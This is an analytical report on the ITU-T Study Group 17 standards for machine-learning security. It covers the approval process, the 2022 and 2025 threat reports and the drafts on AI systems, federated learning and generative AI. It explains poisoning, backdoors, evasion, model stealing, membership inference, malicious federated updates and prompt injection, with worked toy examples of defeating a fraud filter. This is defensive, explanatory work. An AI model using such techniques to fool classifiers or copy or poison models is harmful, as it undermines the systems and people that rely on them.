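# Machine-learning security standards in ITU-T Study Group 17

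## How Study Group 17 makes standards, and the attacks it wants to stop

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for telecommunications and digital technologies. Ten study groups do the technical work of its standards arm, the Telecommunication Standardization Sector (ITU-T), and Study Group 17 (SG17) is responsible for security. SG17 maintains X.509, the certificate format browsers use to check a website's identity. Since a workshop in 2019, it has also worked on the security of machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour by fitting a model to examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

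Because machine-learning models learn from examples, they can be attacked in ways that ordinary software cannot. An attacker can corrupt a model by planting false examples in its training data, without changing its code. Even an attacker who can only send inputs to the model may find a few that cause errors. SG17 has published reports on such attacks and is drafting standards to counter them. How binding each text is depends on the type of document and its stage in ITU's approval procedure.

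### Members and documents

ITU has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, according to *Industry Engagement Status by ITU-T SG17* by SG17's chair, Taddei (2026). Companies can join as Sector Members or as Associates of a single study group, and universities have their own category. Under ITU's rules of procedure, in *Resolution 1* (2022), a chair may also invite outside experts, who can present papers and join the discussion but cannot take part in decisions. States hold the strongest position. They supplied nearly 69% of ITU's revenue in 2024, compared with just under 10% from non-state members, and they alone decide on the slower of ITU's two approval routes.

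Every four years a world assembly decides which study groups exist and which Questions each one gets. "Question" is ITU's word for an area of work, in practice a standing topic with its own team inside a study group. Q16/17 is Question 16 of SG17. To open a new Question, at least four members normally have to commit to supporting the work, for instance by writing contributions or supplying editors.

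Work within a Question is divided into work items, each of which is one document under development. A work item has a provisional name until it gets a number. For example, X.sr-AI is now X.2211, a draft set of security requirements for AI systems that has reached the "determined" stage described below.

Most work items aim at either a Recommendation or a Technical Report. A Recommendation is an ITU-T standard that can set requirements for products, but compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A Technical Report is purely informational. In a draft revision of the rules for such reports, ITU (2018) required each one to state that it contains no mandatory provisions and should not be used as a normative reference, meaning a text that one must follow to comply with a Recommendation. A list of threats in a Technical Report therefore creates no requirements unless a Recommendation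 adopts it. The study group also has no duty to update its reports, even though attacks change quickly.

### From proposal to approval

A work item begins with a written proposal. Under ITU's January draft revision of its working methods (ITU, 2026), the proposal needs the support of at least two members, each of which must name experts to work on the text. An item that draws no contributions for 18 months normally lapses. SG17 accepts most proposals. It took on 71 of the 78 items that members proposed at its June 2026 meeting (ITU, *Executive Summary*, 2026) and 55 of 65 at the previous meeting (ITU, *Executive Summary*, 2025). A new entry in the work programme is therefore weak evidence of anything beyond its sponsors' interest.

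Members then send in contributions, and the editors work what the group accepts into a baseline text, which records what members agree on at that point. A draft usually goes through several baselines. ITU keeps them behind a members' login, so outsiders can see a draft's title, summary and status but usually not its wording.

Texts with policy or regulatory implications, and texts whose scope is in any doubt, go through the traditional approval process (TAP). Other technical texts go through the alternative approval process (AAP).

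TAP starts when the study group, or one of the working parties into which it sorts its Questions, judges a draft mature enough to put to governments. The draft is then called "determined". At least three months before the meeting that will decide on it, the director of ITU-T's secretariat, the Telecommunication Standardization Bureau (TSB), announces this to all members and asks member states whether the study group may consider the draft for approval. Only member states can reply. If at least 70% of those that reply agree, or if none reply, the draft goes forward. States that object should give their reasons and suggest changes.

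The threshold for approval is much higher at the meeting, where a formal objection from a single state delegation stops the text and returns it to the study group. A delegation with doubts can instead record a reservation, abstain, or ask for up to four more weeks to consider. Large late changes to the text normally delay the decision until another meeting.

Under AAP, a draft can be approved without a poll of governments. Once a meeting has given a draft its "consent", the secretariat posts it for a four-week Last Call in which both companies and states can comment. If only editorial corrections come in, the draft is approved. Otherwise, experts work through the comments and post a new version for another three weeks. If that version still attracts comments, it goes to the next study group meeting. The process takes two months on average and can take as little as five weeks, according to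 ITU's *Standards approval*. A Recommendation has the same status whichever route it took.

SG17 currently sends most of its texts through TAP, although ITU describes AAP as the route for the vast majority of its standards. The June 2026 meeting summary lists 21 texts determined under TAP and seven consented under AAP. All twelve Recommendations started at that meeting by Question 16, the group's new home for AI security, are also due to go through TAP. An AI security standard from SG17 is therefore likely to wait about half a year between determination and approval, and any one government can block it at the end.

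A Technical Report can be published once the study group agrees to it at a meeting, without a consultation of governments or a Last Call. SG17 agreed to 13 Technical Reports in June 2026.

### A determined draft that failed

Determination does not guarantee approval, as X.2210, on digital watermarking, recently showed. A digital watermark is a mark, often invisible, that software embeds in an image, video or other file so the owner can trace a leak or show where the file came from. The draft gives guidance on choosing watermarking algorithms and offering them as a service, and it covers content from generative AI. ITU's *Implementation guidelines for digital watermarking* shows that SG17 registered the work item in March 2024 with Alibaba, Ant Group and China Mobile as supporters. Alibaba submitted a new baseline in March 2025 and submitted *Draft new Recommendation ITU-T X.ig-dw* (2025)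 for determination that November. SG17 determined the text on 11 December.

The secretariat asked states in ITU's *TSB Circular 104* (2026), dated 13 February, whether SG17 could consider X.2210 and ten other drafts for approval, and gave them until 20 May to reply. The editors were still revising X.2210 when the meeting opened on 1 June. They posted ITU's *6th Revised baseline text for X.2210 (ex X.ig-dw)* (2026) on 31 May and replaced it on 4 June and again on 5 June. On 10 June, SG17 approved the ten other drafts but turned down X.2210.

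ITU's *TSB Circular 142* (2026), the official notice of the result, lists X.2210 as "Not approved" and gives no reason. The rules allow several possible reasons: too few states may have supported considering the text, one delegation may have opposed it in the room, or the late changes may have been too large to decide on. The first is perhaps less likely, because the editors revised the text twice during the meeting and would have had little reason to hurry if it could not come up for a decision, but this is a guess. The rejection need not be final, though ITU's *Circulars* up to 26 November 2026 include no new consultation on X.2210. States must receive three months' notice, so approval at the next plenary in January 2027 is almost impossible.

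Such failures are rare. Across the December 2025 and June 2026 plenaries, SG17 approved 20 of the 21 drafts that came up for decision under TAP. A determined text will therefore probably become a standard, but nobody can claim to comply with that standard until SG17 approves it.

### Four meanings of AI security

SG17 uses "AI security" in four senses, which are set out in the text of Question 16, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) security*. Security of AI means protecting AI systems from threats such as model poisoning, adversarial attacks and unauthorized access, and X.2211 falls under this sense. Security through AI means using AI as a defensive tool, for example to detect intrusions or assess risks. Security against the misuse of AI deals with criminals and other adversaries who use AI to attack. SG17 has begun a report on the offensive hacking capabilities of large language models that fits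 this description. Security in AI-enabled applications concerns the risks that appear when sectors such as healthcare or finance build AI into their services. A planned Recommendation on AI agents in public health is an example.

Titles alone can make it hard to tell whether a standard secures AI or uses AI for security. ITU's *Guidelines for data security using machine learning in big data infrastructure* (2025), numbered X.1753, describes using machine learning to protect large data stores. A model monitors how people and programs collect, store and process the data, and detects abnormal behaviour so that operators can respond early. SG17 approved X.1753 on 11 December 2025, as ITU's *TSB Circular 97* (2025) confirms. Question 16 has its own similar text at the determined stage, X.2214, which describes an architecture for using AI to check whether an app's use of data matches its privacy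 policy.

Counting the SG17 standards with "AI" or "machine learning" in the title therefore overestimates how much the group has done about attacks on models. The two subjects overlap because the kind of detector that X.1753 recommends is itself a model. An attacker can evade it by influencing its training data or by finding activity that it misclassifies as normal.

### The attacks

The text of Question 16 mentions poisoning and adversarial attacks but defines neither. The main attacks differ in how much of the system the attacker can reach and what the attacker wants from it.

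| Attack | What the attacker can touch | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | A model that makes more errors, either everywhere or on chosen inputs |
| Backdoor | Training data, or the model before its users receive it | A model that works normally until an input contains a trigger of the attacker's choice |
| Evasion | Inputs to a finished model | A wrong answer on an altered input, known as an adversarial example |
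| Model extraction | Queries to a finished model, and its answers | A working copy of the model |
| Membership inference | Queries and answers, plus a record of interest | Knowledge of whether that record was in the training data |

These definitions agree in substance with the 2025 edition of AI 100-2, the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and capabilities. Some of the vocabulary differs. NIST treats most backdoors as a form of poisoning. It classes model extraction, which SG17's texts call "model stealing", as a privacy attack, although the attack leaks the owner's model and not necessarily personal data. NIST also separates data poisoning from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. This can happen in federated machine learning,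 where several parties train a shared model by exchanging updates and keep their data to themselves, because a dishonest party can send a harmful update. Question 16 uses only the phrase "model poisoning", and it is unclear whether this includes tampering with data. For generative AI, NIST adds a separate branch with attacks such as prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text that a language model reads.

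Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because a normal test set almost never contains the trigger, so a model with a backdoor can score as well as a clean one. Membership inference usually exploits models' tendency to be more confident about records they trained on than about similar new ones. The harm depends on the data. If every record in a training set came from patients with one disease, learning that a person's record was in the set reveals their diagnosis.

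Evasion is the easiest of these attacks to work through by hand. The numbers that follow are an illustration and describe no real product. Suppose a fraud filter measures four features of a payment, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results. It blocks the payment if the total is above zero. The weights are (2, -1, 3, -2), and one fraudulent payment has the features (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4). Its score is

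2(0.5) - 1(0.4) + 3(0.2) - 2(0.4) = +0.4,

so the filter blocks it. The attacker now moves every feature by 0.1 against the sign of its weight: down where the weight is positive, up where it is negative. The features become (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.5), and the score becomes

2(0.4) - 1(0.5) + 3(0.1) - 2(0.5) = -0.4.

The payment goes through. Each small change moved the score in the same direction, so the effects added up to 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8. Any step larger than 0.05 would have been enough.

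Random noise of the same size would probably have failed. There are sixteen ways to move each of the four features up or down by 0.1, and only two of them bring the score below zero. The attack works because the attacker picks the direction, and it gets stronger as the number of features grows. With 1,000 features and weights that average 2 in size, steps of 0.001 are enough to shift the score by 2. An image has many thousands of pixel values, so changes too small for a person to notice can alter how a model classifies it. A neural network has no fixed list of weights that gives the direction, but an attacker with access to the model can calculate which way to move each input value. Real attackers also face limits that this arithmetic leaves out. For example, a fraudster can freely change the amount of a payment but not the age of the account it comes from.

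Extraction can also help an attacker evade the same filter. Suppose the attacker does not know the weights, but the filter returns its score with every answer. The attacker submits one payment, then raises the first feature by 0.1 and submits it again. The score rises by 0.2, so the first weight must be 2. Three more queries, one for each remaining feature, reveal the other weights, so after five queries the attacker has an exact copy of the filter. Copying a complex model takes far more queries, and the copy is rarely exact, but it may be close enough for the attacker to design adversarial examples on it in private and then use them on the original. If the filter returned only "blocked" or "accepted", each answer would reveal less, and the attacker would need more queries to copy it.

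## The published threat analyses of 2022 and 2025

SG17's work on machine-learning security began with a one-day workshop in Geneva on 21 January 2019, the day before one of the group's regular meetings. The workshop's aims covered both attacks on AI and the use of AI for defence (ITU, 2019). They included identifying the security requirements of AI applications and the ways attackers might subvert AI used in security systems.

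Two of the day's four sessions dealt with using AI for security, and only one with threats to AI applications. According to ITU's *How can AI impact security?*, Alibaba reported that its risk engine had cut the fraud rate at the payment service Alipay by 84%, and ZTE presented a model for finding stealthy intrusions. Mikko Karikytö of Ericsson pointed out that attackers could make image-recognition software detect things that were not there. Some participants wondered whether it was too early to standardize anything in AI.

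ITU (2019) then collected each session's suggestions to SG17 in an outcome report. Participants in the defence sessions asked for specific projects, such as a work item on using machine learning against unknown threats. Those in the session on threats to AI mostly asked for vocabulary: levels of autonomy like those for self-driving cars, levels of privacy protection, and a taxonomy of AI types. They also wanted common formats for training and testing classifiers, so that people could compare results. The closing panel advised SG17 to start with terminology, draw up a roadmap from an analysis of gaps in existing standards, and divide the work among several Questions, with Question 2 responsible for a security framework. The outcome report does not mention poisoning, adversarial examples or model theft.

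At the next meeting, SG17 added AI to the text of Question 2. ITU (2019) later listed new work items, but none was about securing AI.

### How the first report came about

In April 2021, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) made the proposal that led to SG17's first report on threats to AI. The proposal's title in ITU's *Proposal for new work item* (2021) was "Basic security assessment framework for AI products, applications and services". Such a framework would presumably have helped someone judge whether a product was secure.

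The plan shrank within weeks. By 23 April, the title had become "Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology" (ITU, *Proposal for new work item X.sec-ai*, 2021). The provisional name, X.sec-ai, still had the prefix that SG17 gives to security Recommendations. When the meeting closed on 30 April, ITU (2021) listed the item as TR.sec-ai, a Technical Report. ITU's public pages give no reason for either change.

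The item went to Question 15 rather than Question 2. This was an odd choice, since the other four items Question 15 took on at that meeting all concerned quantum key distribution, which uses quantum physics to share encryption keys. China Unicom, a state-owned telecom operator, joined MIIT in submitting both ITU's *1st Revised baseline text for TR.sec-ai* (2021) and ITU's *2nd Revised baseline text for TR.sec-ai* (2022). SG17 agreed to the report on 20 May 2022, according to ITU (2022), more than three years after the workshop.

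### Threats by life cycle

ITU's *Guidelines for security management of using artificial intelligence technology* (XSTR-SEC-AI, 2022) is a 12-page text for telecommunications and information technology companies. It divides the life of an AI product into four phases. "Design and manufacturing" includes testing and, in effect, training. "Deployment and application" covers installation and daily use, and "maintenance and upgrading" covers changes after delivery. In "abandonment and destruction", the owner retires the system and deletes its data and models. For each phase, the text lists sources of threats and the effects of each source. The table below restates this list in plainer words.

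| Phase | Source of the threat | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacturing | Imperfect infrastructure | Planted backdoors, vulnerable code, and unbalanced, poisoned or leaked training data |
| | Weaknesses of AI technology | Poor robustness, unexplainable results, bias |
| | Design errors | Uncontrollable behaviour |
| | Inadequate testing | Late discovery and repair of problems |
| Deployment and application | Untrusted environment | Unauthorized access, unauthorized use |
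| | Security attack | Eight kinds of attack |
| | Insecure usage | Abuse and malicious use |
| Maintenance and upgrading | Outdated test data | Missed security problems in models that keep learning |
| | Incorrect objective | Breaches of law or ethics |
| Abandonment and destruction | Incomplete destruction | Leaks of personal data |

The eight attacks are adversarial examples, backdoors, model stealing, "model feedback misdirection", "reverse data recovery", "member reasoning", attribute inference and the exploitation of code vulnerabilities. Some of these names are rarely used elsewhere. Member reasoning is membership inference, and the name is probably a translation, because the Chinese word *tuili* can mean both "reasoning" and "inference". Researchers usually call reverse data recovery model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers. In attribute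 inference, an attacker who already knows some facts about a person uses the model to guess another, such as an illness. Model feedback misdirection most likely means giving false feedback to a model that keeps learning after release, for instance by marking spam as legitimate mail. The editors define 28 terms at the start of the report but none of the eight attacks.

The six security objectives go well beyond security in the usual sense. They are compliance with law and social ethics, reliable functions under constant human control, protection of data, fair decisions, explainable behaviour, and the ability to trace the cause of an incident. Two of them do not match the list of attacks well. The reliability objective requires expected results "within the specified operating conditions", but an attacker has no reason to stay within those conditions. The data objective covers theft of data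 but not of the model, although model stealing is one of the eight attacks.

The management advice takes up about a page and would suit almost any new technology. An organization could set up an AI security department, appoint experts in the teams that use AI, and create a separate body to inspect their work. It could also write down its goals, its methods for each phase and its operating procedures, and hire and train more specialists. Keeping the inspectors separate is sensible, but the advice leaves out the decision that matters most to a company with a launch date, which is who may stop a release when the inspectors find a problem.

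The technical measures fall into four groups according to what they protect:

- **Service:** access limits, monitoring, and spare models that do the same job, so that one model's mistake does not settle the outcome. "Security fusing", which seems to mean a kind of circuit breaker, changes how the system makes decisions when a model's confidence changes.
- **Algorithm:** ways to make a model more robust, fair and explainable, and a watermark to show who owns it.
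- **Data:** encryption and other privacy techniques, records of where data came from, and the removal of bad data.
- **Platform:** checks on the machine-learning software itself. They include "fuzzy testing", normally called fuzzing, in which testers feed a program malformed input to find flaws.

A final table sorts these measures by life-cycle phase. No table links them to the threats, so readers have to make that connection themselves.

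### Three threats and their countermeasures

The editors suggest several measures against training-data poisoning. An organization can look for records that differ from normal data, then delete or repair them. It can hide a label in the data with the provider's name, the collection time and a hash, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the data. It can also keep this history on a blockchain. To guard against unbalanced data, whether or not the imbalance is deliberate, the editors recommend limiting how much training data each user contributes.

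The label helps catch later tampering and trace bad data to its provider. It cannot show that the provider was honest, because data that was already poisoned when the provider made the label will still match its hash. The limit per user makes an attack harder. If each user may contribute 100 records, for example, an attacker who needs 2,000 poisoned ones must control 20 accounts. The editors do not explain how to choose the limit, or how unusual a record must be before someone deletes it. Poisoned records that resemble ordinary ones would pass the search anyway.

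The longest list of defenses is for adversarial examples. An organization can train a second model to recognize them, include simulated attacks in the training data, add randomness to the model, smooth its responses, or rebuild each input to remove small malicious changes. A determined attacker can work around many of these defenses. The second model is vulnerable to the same kind of attack as the first, and an attacker can average out randomness by sending the same input many times. Spare models offer limited protection because an example that fools one model often fools others trained on similar data.

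The editors also recommend testing robustness by simulating an attack. This is good advice, but the result depends on how much the simulated attacker may change the input, and the editors don't give a limit or a method for choosing one. Two testers could both follow the guidance and get opposite results for the fraud filter described earlier. One who allowed changes of 0.04 to each feature would see the filter block the fraudulent payment, while one who allowed 0.06 would see it let the payment through.

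For model stealing, ITU recommends authenticating users and limiting how many queries they send and how often, so that attackers cannot collect enough answers to copy a model or infer who was in its training data. This is probably the most usable advice in the report because it addresses named threats, operators can apply it with ordinary software, and it leaves the model unchanged. It still needs specific limits. Suppose copying a model takes a million queries and each account may send 1,000 a day. One account would need almost three years, but 100 accounts would need ten days, so the operator also has to detect accounts that work together. The limit would not protect the fraud filter, since five queries were enough to copy it. The report does not mention the simple alternative of returning only the decision and hiding the score.

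The other measure against theft, a watermark in the model file, could help an owner prove that someone had taken the file. The watermark may not carry over to a copy that an attacker trained on the model's answers.

### Where the 2022 report is thin

The entry on detecting backdoors gives no method of detection. The editors point to the hidden trigger and call detection "very challenging". Elsewhere they suggest rebuilding inputs, which may destroy a trigger, and checking a model file before loading it, which may reveal a crude manipulation. But a model with a backdoor can have a normal format, size and range of parameters, which are among the things the file check covers.

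There is also no attacker model, a description of what the attacker knows, what they can reach and what resources they have. Without one, a company cannot tell whether to prepare for a customer with a script or an employee with access to the training data. The table gives its 24 effects equal weight, so a backdoor ranks no higher than unbalanced data.

The seven entries in the bibliography are six standards, mostly vocabularies, and NIST's 2012 guide to risk assessment. The editors cite them only for definitions, and none is about adversarial machine learning. Readers therefore have no source on how well any of the measures works.

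Some of these omissions follow from the type of document. SG17 published the report as informative guidance, and a pass mark for robustness tests would belong in a Recommendation. A list of threats and techniques is a reasonable starting point for a manager new to the subject. The missing definitions and references are harder to excuse, because such a report is meant only to inform readers.

### Threats by layer: AI in connected devices

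The 2025 report also began as a more ambitious proposal. In March of that year, China Unicom asked for a set of security guidelines (ITU, *Proposal to initiate a new work item*, 2025). In April, SG17 accepted a Technical Report confined to threats, which ITU (2025) listed under Question 7. China Unicom was the only source of ITU's *The 2nd revised baseline text for XSTR.saAIoT* (2025) in November, and SG17 agreed to the report on 11 December.

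ITU's *Security threat analysis for artificial intelligence of things on devices* (2025), or XSTR.saAIoT, covers connected devices that use AI, such as drones, wearables and industrial sensors. These devices usually belong to a larger system. They take measurements and act on them but have little computing power. A nearby "edge" computer, such as a factory gateway, handles data from many devices. Cloud servers train the models and send smaller versions to the devices.

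The editors separate three kinds of threat. General threats to connected devices include default passwords, unencrypted data and malware added in the supply chain. General threats to AI include data poisoning and five of the eight attacks listed under deployment in 2022, now given their usual names and briefly explained. This part omits the other three, which are attribute inference, false feedback and the exploitation of code vulnerabilities. The explanation of model poisoning is wrong or at least confusing, because it describes the attack as putting adversarial examples into the training data, which mixes up three different attacks. The remaining threats are specific to AI on devices, and the editors sort them into five layers.

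| Layer | What it contains | Threats |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Uses such as smart homes and transport, where model outputs lead to actions | Weaker performance, weaker resistance to adversarial examples, poisoning and backdoors |
| Network | Links between devices, edge and cloud | Model theft, inconsistent model versions, denial-of-service attacks |
| Data | Collection, preparation and storage of data on the device | Poor integrity, noise, missing data, duplicates, privacy breaches |
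| System | Operating system and the software that runs models | Resource overload, several models competing on one device, poor coordination between processors |
| Hardware | Sensors, chips and moving parts | Hardware vulnerabilities, physical manipulation |

In the best example, from the hardware layer, an attacker applies a strong magnetic field near a current sensor in a power grid, the model misjudges the load, and the system wrongly cuts the power. The attacker does not break into a computer or change a message. Encryption and hashes would not help, because the false reading comes from the real sensor. A simple switch that cuts the power above a fixed current would react to the same reading, so the editors go too far when they argue that ordinary connected devices only have to guard against tampering with data, while devices with AI also face errors caused by the physical environment.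 A model does add uncertainty, because engineers can calculate exactly which readings trip a simple switch but usually cannot do this for a neural network.

The application layer has a problem specific to AI. To fit a model onto a small device, developers remove some of its parameters or store them less precisely. According to ITU, the smaller model may be less accurate and easier to fool. A company that tested only the full model in the cloud could therefore miss weaknesses in the version its customers use. The editors give no measurements of this effect.

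In the network layer, devices have to download their models, so an attacker who intercepts the download gets the model without querying it. Updates also fail or arrive late, which leaves some devices running old versions. Frequent updates make denial-of-service attacks, which flood a network with traffic, harder to recognize because update traffic is also heavy and unusual. A filter that is too strict may block the updates.

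Other entries are less convincing. In the detailed analysis, nine of the 16 threats involve no attacker. Duplicate records, lost data packets and overloaded processors can cause harm, but they are mainly reliability problems. The entry on several models sharing a device covers the fair division of resources but omits the more obvious security question of whether one app could spy on another's data or model. In the hardware layer, the editors say that some AI devices run a higher risk of malicious firmware because they use "open-architecture" processors such as ARM, while most ordinary connected devices use closed ones. But ARM's designs are proprietary, and many ordinary connected devices use them.

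The layers also overlap. The editors describe the system layer as isolated from other computers, but they illustrate it with a network attack in which an attacker intercepts messages to an edge computer and changes instructions for traffic lights. The detailed analysis puts interception in the data layer.

The 2025 report contains no countermeasures. It makes service providers and developers responsible for users' security, but does not assign any particular threat to either of them. The editors write that they have organized existing studies, yet they cite only ITU and ISO/IEC documents. They discuss AI agents that could act on sensor data and control devices, but do not analyse what would happen if someone manipulated such an agent. The guidelines that China Unicom originally wanted are now a separate project, which SG17 registered in April 2026 as a planned Recommendation, with China Unicom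 and China Telecom as supporters (ITU, *Security guidelines for Artificial Intelligence of Things on Devices*, 2026).

### Life cycle or layers?

Sorting by life cycle shows when a threat arises and therefore who should deal with it. Backdoors appear twice in the 2022 table, under design, when someone plants them, and under deployment, when someone uses them. A company's operations team may therefore face an attack that only its developers or their suppliers could have prevented. The life cycle also includes the end of a product's life, when a discarded device may still hold personal data and a working model. This threat has no place in the five layers. The draft Recommendation X.2211 keeps the life-cycle approach but uses six stages.

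Sorting by layer shows where an attacker can get in. The 2022 report lists model stealing once, under deployment, with limiting queries as the main defence. The 2025 report shows why limiting queries is not enough for a device that downloads its model. In the 2022 table, the magnetic-field attack would probably count as an adversarial example, which would lead the reader to filters and robust training when a shielded or second sensor might work better.

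Analysing threats by layer shows less clearly how an attack develops over time than analysing them by life cycle. The 2025 report lists poisoning under the device's application layer, although the device often only runs a model that someone else trained in the cloud. A manufacturer could therefore overlook the training data if it worked only through the five layers of its own product, or the radio link if it used only the life cycle.

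A company could combine the two analyses in a grid, with the four phases along one side and the five layers along the other, and ask what could go wrong in each of the 20 squares. To decide which squares to protect first, it would also need to know how likely and how harmful each attack is, which neither report estimates.

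## What the draft Recommendations require and how AI security would be tested

SG17 hopes to turn lists of threats like these into requirements. It has drafted three Recommendations: X.2211 on AI systems in general, X.2212 on federated machine learning and X.2213 on services that use generative AI. All three are determined but not yet approved. ITU began consulting member states on them in June 2026 and has announced no decision in its circulars up to 26 November. The next realistic chance to approve them is the plenary of 20 to 29 January 2027, because the virtual plenary tentatively scheduled for 9 December is only for finishing letters to ITU-T's advisory group.

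ITU-T restricts the determined texts of X.2211 and X.2213 to members (ITU-T, 2026). The one-paragraph public summaries of the three drafts describe threats and aims but quote no requirements.

### X.2211 and the life of an AI system

SG17 registered X.2211, then called X.sr-AI, in September 2023 and took two years and nine months to determine it. All its supporters are Korean: the government, Soonchunhyang University, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA). According to ITU-T's *Security requirements for artificial intelligence systems* (2023), the draft sets detailed requirements for six stages, which the editors adapted from a scheme by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries:

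1. Planning
2. Data preparation
3. Model design
4. Model training and development
5. Model deployment
6. Operation, monitoring and maintenance

The 2022 report put the first four of these into a single phase. Separating them helps when different organizations handle different stages. Suppose a hospital buys labelled scans, pays a contractor to train a model on them and then runs the model itself. The data seller, the contractor and the hospital could each look up the requirements for their own stage, and the hospital could write the relevant ones into its contracts.

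The six stages include no separate stage for retirement, which the 2022 report covered under "abandonment and destruction", or for testing, which may come under training and development. The full text may well deal with both, but a company that used the six stages as a checklist could forget to wipe an old model.

### The ISO/IEC standards behind it

X.2211 refers to two joint texts from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO/IEC 27090 covers security threats to AI systems, and ISO/IEC 27091 covers privacy. The Korean-backed draft takes its "AI system model" from 27091. The term presumably means a description of a system's parts and how they connect, not a trained model.

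Neither ISO/IEC 27090 nor 27091 was finished when SG17 determined X.2211, so the editors of X.2211 must have worked from drafts. ISO/IEC (2026) published 27090 four months later, on 14 October. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a final draft of 27091 for formal approval on 13 July, and it was still at that stage in October. The use of drafts should not delay approval of X.2211, because the summary cites both texts with the prefix "b-", which ITU uses for background reading in a bibliography. A company could comply with X.2211 without following either of them. Texts rarely change much so late, but if the system model in 27091 did change, X.2211 would depend on an outdated version.

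*ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), by the security consultancy IsecT, describes the published standard. The standard covers at least a dozen threats, including poisoning, evasion, model stealing, membership inference and prompt injection. Each has about a page explaining the attack, the damage it can do, and how to detect and limit it. An annex maps the attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk, so sorting threats by life cycle is not something X.2211 adds.

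ITU-T presents X.2211 as adding detail to 27090. The summary calls the measures in 27090 "high-level mitigations" and describes X.2211 as a comprehensive set of detailed requirements. In an invented example, a high-level mitigation might be to limit how often users can query a model. A detailed requirement might oblige the operator to block any account that sends more than 1,000 queries a day and to keep the logs for six months. An auditor could check whether the operator meets the detailed requirement, but whether it has applied the high-level mitigation would be open to argument. It will not be clear whether X.2211 is that specific until ITU publishes it.

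IsecT also points out that 27090 concentrates on deliberate attacks by capable outsiders and largely ignores accidents and insiders. An employee with access to the training data is well placed to poison it, so X.2211 would be more useful if it covered insiders.

The privacy text overlaps with X.2211 too. IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27091* (2025), which describes an earlier draft, lists membership inference, model inversion, poisoning and the extraction of training data among the threats. A company that builds AI may therefore find the same attack in three documents. Price could influence which one it reads, since most ITU Recommendations are free to download, while ISO/IEC charged 67 Swiss francs even for a draft of 27091.

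### X.2212 and the dangers of shared updates

SG17 registered X.2212, formerly X.srm-fml, in March 2024 and determined it on the same day as X.2211. Three Chinese companies support it: China Information Communication Technologies Group, China Unicom and China Telecom. In federated machine learning, a server sends the current model to several participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, usually by averaging them, and starts the next round.

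According to ITU-T's *Security requirements and measures of federated machine learning* (2024), sharing and combining parameters gives attackers new opportunities. One reason is that the server cannot inspect the clients' data. The 2022 report advised organizations to search their training data for unusual records, but in federated learning only the clients can do that, and a dishonest client will not report itself.

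Updates can also leak the data the system is supposed to protect. If a client trains the fraud filter described earlier for one step on a single payment, the usual method changes each weight in proportion to the matching feature. For the payment (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4), the update might be (0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.04), and the server can read the payment's features from it up to a scale factor. An update based on thousands of payments mixes them together and reveals much less about each one, though it may still reveal something.

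Limits on queries do not help either, because every client already has the model.

In a hypothetical example, ten clients train a model with one parameter. Nine are honest, and each sends an update of +1. The table shows how the tenth client's behavior can affect the result.

| The tenth client | Its update | Mean of all ten | Median of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is honest | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Does no work | 0 | +0.9 | +1 |
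| Attacks | -19 | -1 | +1 |

With the mean, a single attacker reverses the direction of training. The total is 9 - 19 = -10, so the mean of the ten updates is -1. More honest clients would not help much, because the attacker can send a larger negative number. Against 99 honest clients, -199 has the same effect. The median, the middle value when the updates are in order, does not change.

The client that sends 0 is a free-rider, a threat named in the summary of X.2212. It contributes no data or computing time but receives the same finished model as everyone else. It lowers the mean only to 0.9, which slows training slightly, so the other clients may not notice. Using the median does not prevent this, because the free-rider wants the model and has no reason to disturb it. A server could reject updates of exactly 0, but the free-rider could copy the previous round's average and add a little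 noise.

The median also has weaknesses. If five of the ten clients send -19, the two middle values are -19 and +1, so the median is -9. An attacker who can register fake clients may easily reach that number, so checking who may join matters as much as how their values are combined. The median can also fail to reflect honest minorities. If seven hospitals send +1 and three with unusual patients send -3, the median is +1, the same as it would be without those three, whereas the mean is -0.2.

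The server can also cap each update. With a cap of 2 in either direction, it cuts the attacker's -19 to -2, and the mean is 0.7. This works only if the cap is sensible, and it does not stop an attacker who sends small harmful updates for many rounds.

Some defences also conflict with each other. To prevent leaks, clients can encrypt their updates so that the server learns only the sum. The server can still calculate a mean from the sum, but not a median, and it cannot easily tell which client sent -19. A good standard on federated learning would specify when to prefer each defence. The summary of X.2212 says that it contains measures against the threats it covers, but doesn't name those measures.

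IEEE, an engineers' association that also makes standards, already has a 57-page recommended practice on privacy and security in federated machine learning (IEEE, 2024), and ISO/IEC 27090 has an annex on the technique. SG17 lists two IEEE groups among its contacts for X.2212, which should reduce the risk of contradictions.

### Generative AI services and a management framework

The supporters of X.2213 are China, Alibaba, China Unicom and Soonchunhyang University. ITU-T's *Security guidelines for generative artificial intelligence application service* (2024) separates risks common to all AI systems, such as threats to data and models, from risks specific to generative AI services. The second group contains:

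- prompt injection
- "prompt jailbreaking", which means wording a request so that the model ignores its own restrictions
- hallucinations, or false statements that a model presents as fact
- attacks on the interfaces through which other programs use the service (APIs)
- attacks through suppliers

Only the first three are specific to generative AI. Ordinary software also has interfaces and suppliers, and hallucinations can occur without an attacker. The grouping matters less than the accompanying advice, which the summary omits.

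ITU's records give different dates for SG17's determination of the draft. According to the June meeting's summary, a working party determined it on 2 April, but the draft's own entry gives 10 June. After the April meeting, ITU listed the draft for determination in June, so the later date is probably the formal one.

Brazil, Egypt and Malaysia support XSTR.AIsmf, a planned Technical Report. ITU-T's *AI security management framework* (2025) outlines the report, which would explain how an organization should manage AI security, including governance, risk assessment and security controls during development. SG17 registered it in December 2025 and aimed to finish it by January 2027. At registration it had no named editor and no listed contacts with other standards bodies. Contact with ISO and IEC would be useful because they already have a management standard for AI, ISO/IEC 42001, on which 27090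 draws. As a Technical Report, the framework would create no requirements, but a ministry or company with no AI security policy could use it as a template.

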